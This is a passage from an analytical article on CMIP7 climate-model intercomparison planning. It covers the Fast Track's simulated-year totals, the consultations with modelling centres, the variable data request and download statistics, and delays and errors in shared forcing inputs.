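CMIP invites new MIPs to register a short plan, so that others can spot duplicated experiments and clashing names. It also advises MIP leaders to test each experiment on at least one model before asking other centres to run it, to limit the number of runs and variables, and to approach centres early. It advises them to rank their experiments, so that a centre with little time can still contribute something useful, and to offer co-authorship to the people who supply the data. The advice is sensible and much of it answers complaints about CMIP6, but none of it is binding.

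The new arrangement makes it easier for centres to refuse requests. A MIP's leaders now have to persuade centres directly, without CMIP's endorsement, and a centre can postpone a request without missing a common deadline. But there is no longer a single total of requested work that anyone can object to. In the March 2024 survey, 22 of the 28 centres expected to run their models for a selection of community MIPs after the Fast Track, and one was unsure how the growing list of MIPs would unfold. Some of the work that CMIP removed from its own list will probably return to centres as separate requests.

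### Adding up the Fast Track

Dunne and colleagues describe a Fast Track of 33 experiments from ten MIPs, compared with about 190 experiments in the original plan for CMIP6. The table adds up the minimum number of simulated years they list, including repeat runs but not extensions of scenarios beyond 2100.

| MIP | Subject of the experiments | Coupled years | Atmosphere-only or land-only years |
|---|---|---|---|
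| DAMIP | Shares of greenhouse gases, aerosols and natural causes in past climate change | 1,548 | 0 |
| AerChemMIP | Effects of air pollutants and reactive gases | 1,032 | 732 |
| C4MIP | Response of the carbon cycle to emissions and to their removal | 600 | 0 |
| CFMIP | Clouds and other feedbacks | 600 | 196 |
| ScenarioMIP | Six scenarios of future emissions, to 2100 | 474 | 0 |
| DCPP | Forecast for the next ten years or so | 100 | 0 |
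| PMIP | The warm Arctic of 127,000 years ago | 100 | 0 |
| GeoMIP | Cooling the planet with particles in the stratosphere | 50 | 0 |
| RFMIP | Radiative forcing by aerosols and by all causes together | 0 | 532 |
| LMIP | The land since 1850, simulated on its own | 0 | 172 |
| **Total** | | **4,504** | **1,632** |

ScenarioMIP has since added a seventh scenario. At the same length of 79 years, it raises the coupled total to 4,583 years and the whole Fast Track to 6,215. The Fast Track total is about 16% of the 40,000 years offered in CMIP6, and less than a third of the roughly 20,000 in CMIP6's top tier. Nearly all of the reduction is in the experiments CMIP recommends beyond the core.

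Some entries in the totals are uncertain. Dunne and colleagues list a coupled model as necessary for two of the air-pollution experiments but count the 474 years in those experiments as runs with prescribed sea temperatures. If those runs need a coupled model, the coupled total exceeds 5,000 years.

Repeat runs, which average out chance variations in the weather, make up much of the total. Three of the DAMIP experiments are run three times each, one AerChemMIP experiment six times, and the forecast ten times. Without these repeats, the 4,504 coupled years would fall to 2,522, so cutting the number of repeats would save more simulated years than removing any single MIP.

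Other work lies outside the totals:

- **Scenario extensions.** Each continues a scenario for between 50 and 400 years after 2100. Extending all seven would add between 350 and 2,800 years.
- **A longer control run.** The control run should cover the same period as the experiments that researchers compare with it. A scenario that continues to 2500 covers 651 years from 1850, and the historical run branches off only after the first 100 years of the control run. The control run would then need about 750 years instead of 400.
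- **Past forecasts.** The DCPP forecast takes only 100 years, but a centre with a new model first has to "forecast" many past years to find out how reliable the model is. One centre put this at an additional 6,200 years, more than all the coupled runs in the Fast Track. Several centres planned to use their CMIP6 model for the forecast instead.

For a mid-sized model, the computing is modest. At EC-Earth3's CMIP6 rate, all 4,583 coupled years would use about 5.6 million core-hours, an eighth of what the EC-Earth institutes used in all of CMIP6. Newer models will often need more core-hours per simulated year. Staff time may be the tighter limit, because each experiment, however short, needs its own setup and checks. One centre reminded the organisers that the human effort per experiment can range from minimal to prohibitive, and that a count of simulated years doesn't measure it.

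### The two consultations

An experiment-design task team proposed a first version of the Fast Track in September 2023, after talks with the MIPs and users of the output. The organisers then consulted the modelling centres twice. According to the CMIP International Project Office's *CMIP AR7 Fast Track consultation results* (2024), the first round closed on 22 December 2023 and the second on 6 March 2024, alongside a consultation open to the whole community. The working group that oversees CMIP endorsed the final selection after a meeting that month, leaving little time for redesign in response to the second round.

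The CMIP International Project Office's *Fast Track v1 survey analysis* (2024) covers the 25 centres that answered the first round. All 25 planned to contribute to CMIP7, and the scenarios were the only experiments they all planned to run. The cloud and feedback experiments each attracted 16 to 19 centres, those on air pollutants 12 to 15, and the geoengineering experiment 11. One centre called geoengineering a moral hazard and was leaning towards leaving it out.

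Even the least popular experiment therefore had more than the eight backers that a MIP had needed in CMIP6, so the same threshold would not have excluded any experiments.

They also asked how many simulated years a centre would accept as realistic for the Fast Track:

| Simulated years | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 3,000 | 8 |
| 3,000 to 5,000 | 9 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 7 |
| Other | 2 |

This was a useful question, and nobody seems to have asked it before CMIP6. But Dunne and colleagues do not use the answers to set a ceiling. The final Fast Track, at more than 6,000 years, exceeds what 17 of the 26 answers allowed. Its coupled runs alone would fit within 5,000 years but not within 3,000. The comparison is a little unfair, because a centre may run only part of the set and atmosphere-only years take less computing. Still, the organisers asked centres directly how much they could manage,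 then approved a set that most of them could not run in full.

Centres that wanted to run only some of the experiments could give more than one reason. Nine said there were too many experiments, and nine said they lacked computing power or storage. Four were unsure how much work it would take to publish the data, and only one objected to particular experiments.

In the second round, 27 of 28 centres planned to contribute by the end of 2026. When the organisers asked whether to cut the number of experiments, eight centres said yes, seven said no, another 11 said no but wanted continuing guidance, and two gave other answers. One centre that opposed cuts was content because it could pick the experiments that suited it. Another expected to run only the DECK and the scenarios, so the number of other experiments hardly affected it.

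Centres that favoured cuts named specific candidates. The table compares their suggestions with the set that Dunne and colleagues published.

| Suggested cut | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A sudden pulse of carbon dioxide | Removed; C4MIP had itself asked to withdraw it |
| "What-if" experiments on vegetation | Not in the final set |
| The Arctic 127,000 years ago | Kept |
| Halved carbon dioxide | Kept |
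| Geoengineering | Kept |
| The decadal forecast | Kept |
| Removal of carbon dioxide after a period of constant emissions | Kept |
| Fewer scenarios | Five in the first proposal, six in the paper, then seven |

Smaller cuts to the workload followed the consultations and probably resulted from them. The first proposal listed two historical experiments on pollutants, and some centres thought one was enough. In the final version, centres run one or the other, depending on whether their model simulates atmospheric chemistry. The final version also includes only five experiments on individual gases and pollutants, after centres had indicated that they would run more than three but fewer than 17.

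One centre had tested the Arctic experiment and reported that it needed several centuries, rather than 100 years, to give a reliable result for winter sea ice. The final set includes the experiment and still lists it at 100 years. A shorter experiment takes less computing time, but if the centre was right, the result could be too noisy to use for winter sea ice.

Both rounds could easily miss centres that had given up on CMIP because of the burden, since those centres had little reason to fill in the form. The number of centres that answered each time was only about half the number that had taken part in CMIP6, and nearly all of those that answered intended to take part in CMIP7.

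### Choosing by past use

The final selection favoured experiments that earlier assessments had used. Dunne and colleagues give this as the reason for including the three DAMIP experiments, for instance. One centre had warned in the first round that experiments that served the last IPCC report well might not suit the next one, and suggested leaving room to add simple experiments as the IPCC's work develops. Another said it was seeking national funding for CMIP7 on the grounds that the phase would do something new. A short list of familiar experiments could be easier for that centre to run, but it could also make the funding harder to get.

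Dunne and colleagues also name four research questions for CMIP7, on patterns of ocean warming, dangerous weather, the links between water and carbon, and tipping points. In his review, Jones asked whether they had fitted these questions to the experiments afterwards. They replied that the CMIP Panel had developed the questions in parallel with the Fast Track, and they stopped calling them "guiding" questions. The questions help explain the set of experiments, but they were not criteria for selecting it.

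### A running order and a minimum number of repeats

Letting centres choose their own experiments can leave the gaps in the archive that users complained about after CMIP5. To limit such gaps in the scenarios, the CMIP Panel strongly encourages centres to start with the highest-emission scenario and the one that limits warming most quickly. A centre that runs out of time after these two has still covered both ends of the range, and researchers can compare its results with those of every other centre that started with the same two.

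The order is a compromise between the needs of different users. Groups that turn CMIP output into regional or impact studies were particularly interested in the two upper scenarios, "high" and "medium", and in two at the lower end. The range of scenarios has also shifted since CMIP6. CMIP notes that the highest scenario now has lower emissions than its predecessors, and that, according to preliminary estimates, the lowest no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout the century.

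The design sets few minimums for repeat runs. A centre can take part with one run of each DECK experiment, although the Panel strongly encourages more for the historical run and the scenarios. The DAMIP experiments need at least three runs each, plus at least three historical runs for comparison. A centre that did only the required historical run would have to add two more for DAMIP. The Fast Track totals do not include these extra 344 simulated years.

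Jones argued that the number of repeats should depend on the size of the effect. An experiment with constant emissions produces strong warming that stands out clearly from chance variation, so repeats add little. The change after emissions stop is much smaller, and a single run can easily be misleading. Dunne and colleagues agreed that the experiment in which emissions stop was a strong candidate for more runs, but left the decision to the MIP responsible for it. Jones's principle would be a better basis for allocating computer time than a uniform number of repeats, and the organisers could have applied it to the whole set of experiments.

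### Why CMIP did not choose among the models

Having fewer models run each experiment would also have saved work. While designing CMIP7, the organisers considered choosing in advance which models should run which experiments, but decided against it for reasons Dunne and colleagues explain in an appendix.

There were good arguments for selection. Computing power, energy and staff are limited. Some CMIP6 models simulated past warming that did not match observations, and the IPCC's last assessment combined the models with other evidence instead of treating them all as equally credible. Many models also share code and ancestry, so the second of two closely related models may add little information for the resources it uses.

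But how closely two models were related turned out to be a poor guide to how similar their results would be. The atmosphere component of the Norwegian model NorESM2 is very close to that of the American model CESM2. Yet if carbon dioxide doubled, CESM2 would eventually warm by 5.2°C, one of the highest values in CMIP6, and a version of NorESM2 by only 2.5°C, one of the lowest. Dropping either one as a duplicate would have removed a large part of the range of warming estimates.

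Models are just as hard to rank by quality. A model can do well on temperature and badly on rainfall or the carbon cycle. Dunne and colleagues cite research that found the differences between models' overall scores became less meaningful as the number of measures grew, so any weighting became more arbitrary. Models that warm too much can also be among the best on other measures. A varied set of models is also useful, because researchers need a wide spread to find links between how a model simulates today's climate and how much it warms.

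The deciding argument seems to have been that organisers would have to select models before the CMIP7 runs exist, and only those runs show how the new versions behave. This is convincing for new models but weaker for CMIP6-class models, because researchers already have years of results from models of that generation. In the March 2024 survey, three centres planned to use a CMIP6-class model and six planned to use one alongside a newer model.

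CMIP therefore leaves the selection to the people who use the output. A group that produces regional projections, for example, can use the DECK and Fast Track results to pick the models that do well in its region. Jones supported the decision in his review because he thought that any screening had to fit the particular use, and that CMIP's output had too many uses for a single screen.

This protects the variety of the results but doesn't reduce the centres' workload. In the first consultation, one centre proposed reducing it without ranking them. CMIP would offer a broader set of experiments with a target number of models for each, and centres would sign up for those that suited their model and interests. Most of the arguments in the appendix are about the difficulty of picking the best or most independent models, so they are weak objections to a voluntary scheme. Such a scheme would need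 someone to coordinate it, and the models entered for an experiment might not be typical. The published design goes only part of the way towards this, by suggesting that centres look for gaps in the range of models and contribute runs that fill them.

### Whether the optional experiments are really optional

The centre that proposed target numbers did so because it thought a "manageable" set of experiments would imply that most models should attempt most of it, though it accepted that nobody expected every model to run every experiment. A long list makes it obvious that a centre has to choose, but a centre that skips part of a short list of priorities may look as if it has fallen behind.

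The link to the IPCC makes this worry more serious. When CMIP (2024) opened the second consultation, it described the Fast Track as a way to set priorities that fitted the IPCC's needs and its "likely ambitious timeline". Like the CMIP6 request, which was also voluntary beyond the core, the Fast Track has a single list and a single deadline. Even the timetable for the required DECK depends on the IPCC's schedule, though community MIPs do not have to follow that schedule.

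CMIP's guidance for modellers is unclear about what is required. Its list of requirements includes the "required DECK", but further down it uses "encouraged" for both the DECK and the Fast Track. A reader could conclude that the DECK is optional or that the Fast Track is expected.

In the published reviews, an anonymous referee welcomed separating policy-relevant runs from research but wanted a clearer explanation of how centres could contribute to either or both. The referee also asked whether a model that took part only in a community MIP still had to run the DECK. Dunne and colleagues replied that the DECK remains mandatory for any model whose output goes into the shared archive. In a separate comment, Cath Senior asked them to document how complaints from the centres had shaped the design. She thought this would reassure centres that they could take part and still meet their national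 commitments.

Senior also pointed out that many countries base their national assessments on CMIP. In response, the authors changed the name from "AR7 Fast Track", after the IPCC's seventh assessment report, to "Assessment Fast Track". The new name is more accurate but unlikely to relieve any pressure on centres, since it reminds them that their own governments are also waiting for the results. The final paper states that each experiment is "explicitly optional", as is taking part in a community MIP.

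The best evidence on whether centres saw the Fast Track as compulsory is an anonymous grid that the CMIP International Project Office published from the second consultation. It shows which of the ten MIPs' experiments each centre was likely or very likely to run by the end of 2026. Only two of the 28 centres expected to cover all ten MIPs. The median centre expected to cover six, and six centres expected to run experiments from just one. If centres had thought the Fast Track was compulsory, far more of them would have planned to attempt most of it.

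These plans date from early 2024, when the inputs for the scenarios did not yet exist. Centres may have left experiments out because they lacked the means rather than because they felt free to refuse, and some may have come under more pressure since then. The EC-Earth Consortium intends to contribute to the Fast Track with two versions of its model, a new one and one close to a version it has used extensively. It does not list the experiments it will run. If each version has to complete the DECK, the two together will need 2,310 simulated years for the required core alone.

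The scenarios are optional on paper, but every centre in the first consultation planned to run them, and some wanted CMIP to put them, together with the DECK, ahead of everything else if time ran short. A centre that left them out would be missing from the part of the IPCC's report that governments care about most. Including all seven scenarios brings the core that centres expect to run to about 1,700 simulated years, roughly 50% more than the official minimum. The worry that optional experiments are in practice obligatory is therefore justified for the scenarios, but the centres' plans give it little support for the rest of the Fast Track.

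## Deciding which output to request

A climate model calculates far more than anyone could store, so a centre has to choose in advance which variables to save. For every variable that CMIP requests, staff must convert the output to the common format, check it, store it and make it available for download. Running fewer experiments does not reduce this work for each experiment that remains, so the data request is a separate burden.

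CMIP counts monthly and daily averages of the same physical quantity, such as air temperature near the surface, as separate variables. The space a variable needs depends on how often the centre saves it and at how many heights or depths. The table gives approximate uncompressed sizes for one 165-year historical run, assuming a one-degree grid (64,800 points) and four bytes per value.

| Variable | Size |
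|---|---|
| Monthly, at the surface | 0.5 GB |
| Daily, at the surface | 16 GB |
| Every three hours, at the surface | 125 GB |
| Daily, at 8 heights | 125 GB |
| Daily, at 19 heights | 297 GB |

One variable of the last kind takes as much space as nearly 600 of the first, so the number of variables requested is a poor guide to storage. It is a better guide to staff time, because someone has to match each variable's definition to what the model calculates.

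### How the CMIP6 request was built

A flat list of variables was enough for CMIP3. According to CMIP, the later phases covered so much more science that requesting every variable from every experiment would have wasted resources. For example, some users need very detailed output to produce regional projections, but nobody wants them from most of the experiments. The organisers accepted a more complicated request to keep it smaller.

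*CMIP7 Data Request* (Mackallah, Juckes and colleagues, 2026) describes how output was requested in CMIP6. The database of MIP requests, which Martin Juckes and colleagues documented in 2020, drew on 23 MIPs and linked 90 scientific objectives to 248 groups of variables and 76 groups of experiments. The output a centre had to save depended on which MIPs it supported, which experiments it ran, and how far down the tiers and priority levels it was willing to go. The German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ) built a web tool, *Create Custom CMIP6 Data Request*, to generate the list of required output from these choices.

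The database linked objectives to variables through parts that users could not easily see, so staff could find out that CMIP had requested a variable but had trouble finding out why. This made it hard for a centre with limited storage to decide what to leave out. The MIPs also had little discussion with the people who merged their requests, and several MIPs sometimes proposed different names for similar quantities.

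To save space, CMIP6 often requested a bulky variable for only part of an experiment, such as surface temperature every three hours for three years. But switching an output on and off during a run takes extra work, so many centres either saved the variable for the whole experiment, which used the space the request was meant to save, or did not produce it at all.

### More than 200 million downloads

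Some survey respondents had called the request too long, but others had asked for more variables. Download records are another way to judge the list. *CMIP6 data usage* (Lavoie, Carreric and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 237 million file downloads, totalling roughly 41 PB, from the Earth System Grid Federation between January 2018 and January 2025.

CMIP6 defined 2,062 variables. No centre uploaded any data for 167 of them, and another 84 were available only from data centres that the monitoring service did not cover. That left 1,811 variables with download statistics. The 167 variables without data took up no storage, but staff still had to read their definitions and decide not to supply the data, and the scientists who had requested them received no data.

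To compare the rest, Lavoie and colleagues calculated a ratio for each variable:

R = total size of data downloaded ÷ total size of data available

Suppose ten models each publish 100 GB of a variable, for a total of 1,000 GB. If users download one model's data 50 times and none of the other nine models' data, they download 5,000 GB and R is 5. An R of 5 can therefore mean that users downloaded all the data five times or that they never downloaded most of it.

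The median variable had an R of 5, but a few extreme values pulled the mean up to 21. Monthly eastward wind reached 955, despite the large amount of data available. A measure of upward solar radiation reached 1,353, partly because centres had uploaded so little of it. For just over a quarter of the 1,811 variables, R was below 1, meaning users downloaded less data than the centres had made available.

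Variables differ in size, so a quarter of them need not make up a quarter of the archive, as Lavoie and colleagues point out. The totals suggest that larger variables are used less. Dividing the 41 PB of downloads by the 16 PB of distinct data in the archive gives an average ratio of about 2.6, well below the median of 5, because the variables that fill most of the archive tend to have low ratios.

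Lavoie and colleagues found that downloads were also concentrated in the core experiments and the future scenarios, by both number of files and bytes. Within the core, people mostly downloaded the historical and control runs. The next four most downloaded groups of experiments covered high-resolution models, air pollutants, the causes of past climate change and ten-year forecasts. Each had around a tenth as many downloads as the core or the scenarios.

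The public statistics cover variables and experiments separately, which limits their value for designing a data request. They show that people wanted monthly wind and that people wanted the historical run, but not whether anyone used monthly wind from a specialised experiment on clouds. People designing a request need that detail because they have to decide which variables to request from each experiment.

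### Why low use is weak evidence of low value

Availability affects demand. The Copernicus Climate Change Service, an EU service that offers a small selection of CMIP6 data, received the most requests for the ACCESS-CM2 model. Lavoie and colleagues note that this model is the first on the website's list. R corrects for the amount of data available, but not for how many models it comes from. An analyst who wants to compare 20 models has little reason to download a variable that only three of them published, even if it would have been useful from all 20.

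The records also don't count each user when many researchers share a copy that their institution downloaded once. DKRZ, for example, keeps a 5 PB pool of German CMIP6 output and core data copied from other centres. Stephan Kindermann, who runs the pool, wrote in the open review of *CMIP6 data usage* that recorded downloads from European data centres fell after the large pools opened. This may help explain why European centres published about twice as much data as European users downloaded, while North American users downloaded 3.7 times what their centres published.

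Uncounted copies probably weaken the case for cutting less than they seem to. The pools mainly copy core data, so most of the missing use is likely to be of variables that are already popular. Fox-Kemper (2025), replying to a referee on behalf of the team that chose CMIP7's ocean and sea-ice variables, thought that the records severely undercounted the use of some of the main variables. If so, actual use is even more concentrated than recorded use.

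A more serious difficulty is that a variable can matter a great deal to a few people. Mario Acosta, who led the study of CMIP6's computing costs, reviewed the download study and asked Lavoie and colleagues not to treat downloads as the only criterion, because specialists may need a variable to evaluate a model, study a particular process or reproduce a result. For example, specialists use water isotopes to compare simulated climates of the distant past with chemical traces in natural records. A single download can also serve many people if a group turns the data into regional projections and distributes them.

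Some variables are useful only as a set. To explain why a model's sea ice is shrinking, a researcher may need a complete heat budget, which adds up every gain and loss of heat. The referee Fox-Kemper was answering warned that 60% of the terms in such a budget may be useless without the other 40%. An organiser who removed the least downloaded terms one by one could therefore make the popular ones useless.

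Lavoie and colleagues suggested looking more closely at variables with a low R, and perhaps saving them less often or compressing them more, rather than deleting them all. That is a sensible use of such weak evidence, because if a choice proved mistaken, users would lose some detail rather than the whole variable.

Fox-Kemper's team instead looked for variables that centres had rarely uploaded, and lowered their priority or removed them. Centres may skip a variable because their models do not simulate it or because it is hard to extract, so users may still have wanted it. But removing a variable that no centre supplied does not deprive users of data they already had. Download records are more suitable for choosing which variables every centre should provide than for choosing which to remove, because high use is easier to interpret than low use.

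### A baseline list and a reason for every variable

CMIP7 begins with a baseline list of variables that nearly everyone needs, drawn up by a separate author team. Mackallah and colleagues count 135 variables. E3SM's *CMIP7 Data Request* (2025), a planning page by the team behind the US Department of Energy's climate model, gives an earlier count of 132. CMIP requests 97 of the 135 from all experiments and all repeat runs. The other 38 are recorded daily or more often and take up a lot of space. CMIP requests them only with a clear justification, and only for some runs and years.

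The baseline variables need little storage. In earlier campaigns, the E3SM team submitted about 130 variables per coupled simulation, a selection very similar to the baseline list. After conversion, the data took up 3 GB per simulated year. At that rate, the 1,022 coupled years in CMIP7's required core would need about 3 TB, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. A model with a finer grid would need more.

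Five volunteer teams, directed by a task team, chose the remaining variables. They covered the atmosphere, the ocean and sea ice, land and land ice, the Earth system (including the carbon cycle), and impacts and adaptation. CMIP recruited members through open calls, including people from modelling centres, MIPs and groups that use the data. The teams started from the CMIP6 list, removed variables with limited use and added new ones.

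Each variable had to belong to at least one "opportunity". An opportunity is a description of something people could do with the data, such as producing regional projections or studying past climates. It names the variables and experiments needed, and explains who would use them and why. CMIP7 has 46 opportunities, about half the number of objectives in CMIP6. Their authors also had to rank the variables beyond the baseline:

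- **High:** the opportunity is not viable without them.
- **Medium:** they would let researchers take the work further.
- **Low:** they are more speculative, or only certain centres have agreed to supply them.

A centre selects the opportunities it wants to support, and CMIP's software produces a list of variables for each experiment. Centres that don't want to choose can support every opportunity. The main advantage is that a centre can now decline to serve a purpose, such as supplying data for models of ocean waves, without assessing hundreds of variables individually. Fox-Kemper thought this structure was worth having, although the reasons for requesting a variable may now be scattered across several opportunities and papers.

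The organisers held three rounds of public consultation between August 2024 and March 2025, and announced them on mailing lists that reached more than 1,500 people. Centres received spreadsheets in which they could comment on individual variables or whole opportunities. After the first round, members of the five teams reviewed all the proposals together and merged some that overlapped.

The organisers also made the request easier to carry out. Only five opportunities still include requests for variables from part of an experiment. The organisers moved daily and monthly atmospheric variables from the seven or eight heights requested in CMIP6 to a standard set of 19, so that centres would have fewer formats to handle. This was meant to save staff time, but it takes more storage, because going from eight heights to 19 makes a variable 2.4 times as large. They kept the smaller sets for output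 more frequent than daily because the extra volume could have been too great.

### Too many versions again

Centres had asked for fewer versions and an earlier, stable list. The task team planned three releases, starting in September 2024. The first full version came out that November. The third, version 1.2, was meant to be final when it came out in April 2025, but reviewers then found many technical and scientific problems. By July 2026 there had been 12 releases, including two trial versions and one that the team withdrew after four days because of errors.

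Three centres had critical deadlines around version 1.2.2, in July 2025, and centres have used the request for production since then. Most later changes were small. CMIP told centres that the June 2026 update affected less than 1% of variables. But even a small correction can matter to a centre that has finished its runs. In July 2026 the team changed four sea-ice variables from a snapshot in the middle of the month to one at the start. A centre that had saved only the mid-month value could not recover the start-of-month value by converting its files again.

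CMIP also renamed every variable. Monthly air temperature near the surface changed from "Amon.tas" in CMIP6 to "atmos.tas.tavg-h2m-hxy-u.mon.glb". The new name is less ambiguous because it specifies how the centre should average the data and over which region. However, the team did not settle the names until September 2025. The request lists both names to help centres that built their software around the old ones.

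The version numbers now show whether a correction may disrupt a centre's work, and release notes list what has changed. This makes updates easier to deal with, but DICAD's members had wanted a freeze once the first model started running.

### Whether the request shrank

It hardly did. The table compares the final CMIP6 request with the July 2026 version for CMIP7, using counts by Mackallah and colleagues. Their CMIP6 totals differ slightly from those of Lavoie and colleagues and cover fewer experiments than were eventually registered.

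| | CMIP6 | CMIP7 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical quantities | 1,272 | 1,163 | −8.6% |
| Variables | 2,063 | 1,968 | −4.6% |
| Experiments covered | 294 | 98 | −67% |

The total for CMIP7 includes about 130 variables listed both for the whole globe and for the region south of 30°S. A centre that supplies the global version does not have to produce the regional one. Without these duplicates the list would have about 1,840 variables. That is 11% fewer than in CMIP6, assuming the CMIP6 list had few such pairs. The contents of the list changed more than the total did. About 530 of the CMIP7 variables are new, which means that about 625 of the CMIP6 variables were dropped.

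A centre may still have far less output to save than in CMIP6, but mainly because the request covers a third as many experiments. Mackallah and colleagues expect that number to grow again if other MIPs add experiments later.

The volume of data depends on the model's grid, the number of repeat runs and the opportunities a centre supports, so there is no single figure for it. CMIP instead provides software that each centre can use to make its own estimate, which is more useful to a centre than a global total would be. As a result, though, the published comparison between the two requests is a count of variables, which is a poor guide to storage.

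The procedure made a large reduction unlikely. The teams began with the old list, invited a wider range of people to propose additions, and set no limit on variables or storage. Two of the opportunities in the paper by Fox-Kemper's team, for example, concerned ocean waves and came from outside the team. Requiring a reason for each variable removes only those that nobody will defend, and someone will defend most of them. Fox-Kemper's team aimed to cut the volume and the number of variables where it could. But he told the referee, who had found the CMIP6 request "overwhelming", that community discussion was extremely valuable though "unlikely to reduce data volumes".

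Some added variables save work for users. Researchers often calculate the heat stored in the ocean, which requires downloading temperatures at every depth. CMIP7 asks centres to calculate it once and publish the result, which adds a variable but spares many users a large download. The same is true of the total area of sea ice in each hemisphere. A limit on the number of variables would discourage such additions, so a limit on storage, together with an estimate of staff time, would control the burden better.

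### Letting MIPs manage their own requests

CMIP calls the five teams' variables the "harmonised" part of the request, because the teams have removed duplicates and agreed on definitions. This part complements the baseline list and mainly serves the DECK and the Assessment Fast Track. In July 2023 the CMIP Panel also approved an "unharmonised" part for community MIPs with later timetables. These MIPs will write their own requests and only have to meet technical requirements.

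CMIP told centres in June 2026 that this part will follow the first phase of Fast Track production. MIPs will pick variables from a central register, using software and spreadsheets, and send their lists to the centres that have agreed to take part. Mackallah and colleagues have deliberately left the details open because they depend on funding and on how many MIPs are interested.

A centre that runs only the core should therefore no longer receive requests from MIPs whose experiments it has declined, as centres did in CMIP6. MIPs will also avoid months of consultation. But CMIP had given good reasons for not letting each community define its own opportunities in the harmonised part. Merging the opportunities exposes overlaps and gaps, and lets centres see in one place what the archive is for. A shared register can stop two MIPs from defining the same quantity differently, but they could still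 ask a centre for slightly different versions of the same output at different times, after the centre has finished the run that could have supplied both.

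## Supplying shared inputs and tools on time

Even with a final list of variables, a centre needs the common inputs to start its runs and working software to publish the results. Late inputs were the most common complaint about CMIP6. For CMIP7 the organisers did more of the preparation themselves so that fewer centres would have to repeat the same work. But this means one late or faulty file can hold up every centre that needs it, as happened several times between spring 2025 and summer 2026.

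### Work that CMIP took over

The European Space Agency has hosted a CMIP project office since 2022, according to CMIP (2025). The office gives centres one address for questions, runs help sessions and sends notices about inputs and software. In return, centres have to answer its questionnaires. Between January 2025 and February 2026 it asked them about their plans for the Fast Track, the data request, the disruption that changes to variables would cause, their delivery dates and an error in the ozone data. The forms were short (CMIP estimated 10 to 15 minutes for two of them), and other projects learned from the answers when to expect data.

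CMIP6 already had a shared collection of forcing datasets. For CMIP7, a task team released trial versions of many of these datasets before the final ones, and anyone can report a problem in a public forum. The collection's public log, input4MIPs' *Changelog*, lists every new version. When a version corrects an error, the log usually includes advice on whether to repeat runs that used the old one, so centres don't have to judge alone how serious the error is. They still have to follow the log closely and record which version of each file they used.

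Converting files to the common format was one of the heaviest tasks in CMIP6, and CMIP has updated CMOR, the standard program for doing it. Centres can also run a new checking program on their files before publishing them, which should catch mistakes that users would otherwise find. But files must now pass the most serious checks, and CMIP may remove files that don't comply from the archive's search index. Centres must also repack their files with another tool and update the software on their data servers. If they find an error after publication, CMIP asks them to log it publicly before they withdraw or replace anything.

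Checking how well a simulation matches the real world has often taken months, according to ESA's *New tool accelerates climate model assessment*. The Rapid Evaluation Framework now calculates a standard set of diagnostics automatically. CMIP launched it in October 2025 with CMIP6 data, and a version for CMIP7 followed in spring 2026. A centre can run it privately before publishing, which saves staff from writing their own analysis code for routine checks. To use it, centres must meet an additional quality checklist and supply the variables it needs. CMIP warns users not to read the results as a ranking of "good" and "bad" models, but some users will probably be tempted to, because a public dashboard shows the models side by side.

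The new documentation form, called Essential Model Documentation, covers a model's components, its grids and the publications that describe it. Many centres never completed the documentation in CMIP6. In CMIP7 they cannot publish until reviewers have accepted the form. Documenting a model usually takes several experts, but the web form was hard for them to fill in together. In December 2025 CMIP therefore sent out a spreadsheet for collecting the answers, though most centres would still have to copy them into the web form. By June 2026 the CMIP office was asking centres to supply reviewers, for about 30 minutes a week each, to speed up the process. The new form is still probably less work than the CMIP6 documentation, but a slow review can now delay a centre's entire contribution.

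### The schedule in 2025 and 2026

The table compares planned dates with what happened. The March 2025 date comes from a planning page by the E3SM team, and the rest come from CMIP's notices and the input log.

| Shared item | Planned | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Full set of historical inputs | March 2025 | October 2025 |
| Inputs for the first two scenarios | January 2026 | April 2026 |
| System for publishing output | End of 2025, then February, 11 May and 1 June 2026 | By 4 June 2026 |

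The historical inputs were late partly because some datasets depend on others. Many models don't simulate ozone and need it as an input. The ozone data come from chemistry models, which need the volcanic data first. In spring 2025, centres found missing values in the volcanic data after the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo. Other researchers questioned the data for the 1963 eruption of Agung, which spread the eruption's effects too evenly when they had been mostly in the southern hemisphere. Correcting the volcanic data meant restarting the ozone simulations, and CMIP expected this to delay the ozone and nitrogen data by about two weeks.

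The delay affected some centres more than others. Models that simulate their own chemistry don't need the ozone file, and in March 2025 CMIP had told their centres that everything they needed for the control and historical runs was ready. But the volcanic correction also changed the input for the control run, so a centre that had started promptly could end up with outdated data. Waiting avoided this risk but left less time before the deadline.

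In May 2025, CMIP acknowledged that updates disrupted centres' work and promised to make no more of them, "only retractions", but the updates continued. The ozone data came out on 5 September and needed two corrections by mid-October. The nitrogen data followed on 7 October, and the CMIP Forcings Task Team's *2025-10-14 update* (2025) announced that all the historical inputs were available. Thirteen days later, the suppliers replaced the nitrogen data because some values were wrong by a factor of two.

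The table lists the main corrections and the advice that came with them.

| Date | Input | Problem | Advice to centres that had already used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2025 | Population | Updated files, with no reason given in the log | Restart historical runs |
| 27 October 2025 | Nitrogen | Errors of a factor of two | Restart historical runs |
| February 2026 | Ozone | Jump between the control and historical data | Repeat historical runs if possible |
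| 23 February 2026 | Scenario emissions | Small negative values and other minor faults | Restart if possible |
| 20 March 2026 | Nitrogen | Jump between the control and historical data | No need to repeat |
| 14 April 2026 | Scenario emissions | Hydrogen from burning vegetation set to zero | Repeat only if the model uses it |
| 11 July 2026 | Scenario emissions | Wrong seasonal pattern for aviation | No need to repeat |

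Some of these errors affected few centres. CMIP's notice of the April error referred to biomass-burning emissions in general, but input4MIPs specifies that only the hydrogen emissions were wrong. That error matters only to models that use hydrogen emissions. The early population error mattered mainly to models that simulate fires, because they use population density to estimate how often people start fires.

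No freeze could have prevented all these changes, because a centre can't reasonably keep using data that are wrong by a factor of two. CMIP decided case by case whether to replace a file or ask centres to repeat a run. It could have announced in advance how serious an error must be to justify either step.

### The ozone error

The ozone error was the most disruptive. A historical run starts from the state of the control run, so its inputs should join smoothly with those of the control run in 1850, but the ozone inputs did not. A model that used the original file would respond to a sudden change in ozone that never happened. The corrected file contained about 10% more ozone in the historical period, mainly because of a vertical shift in the stratosphere.

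On 12 February 2026 CMIP told centres that the Panel's co-chairs recommended repeating the control run, the historical run and other affected DECK experiments where possible. Four days later it withdrew the advice for the control run because the control data had been sound. Centres then only had to repeat the historical run and related experiments such as the atmosphere-only run.

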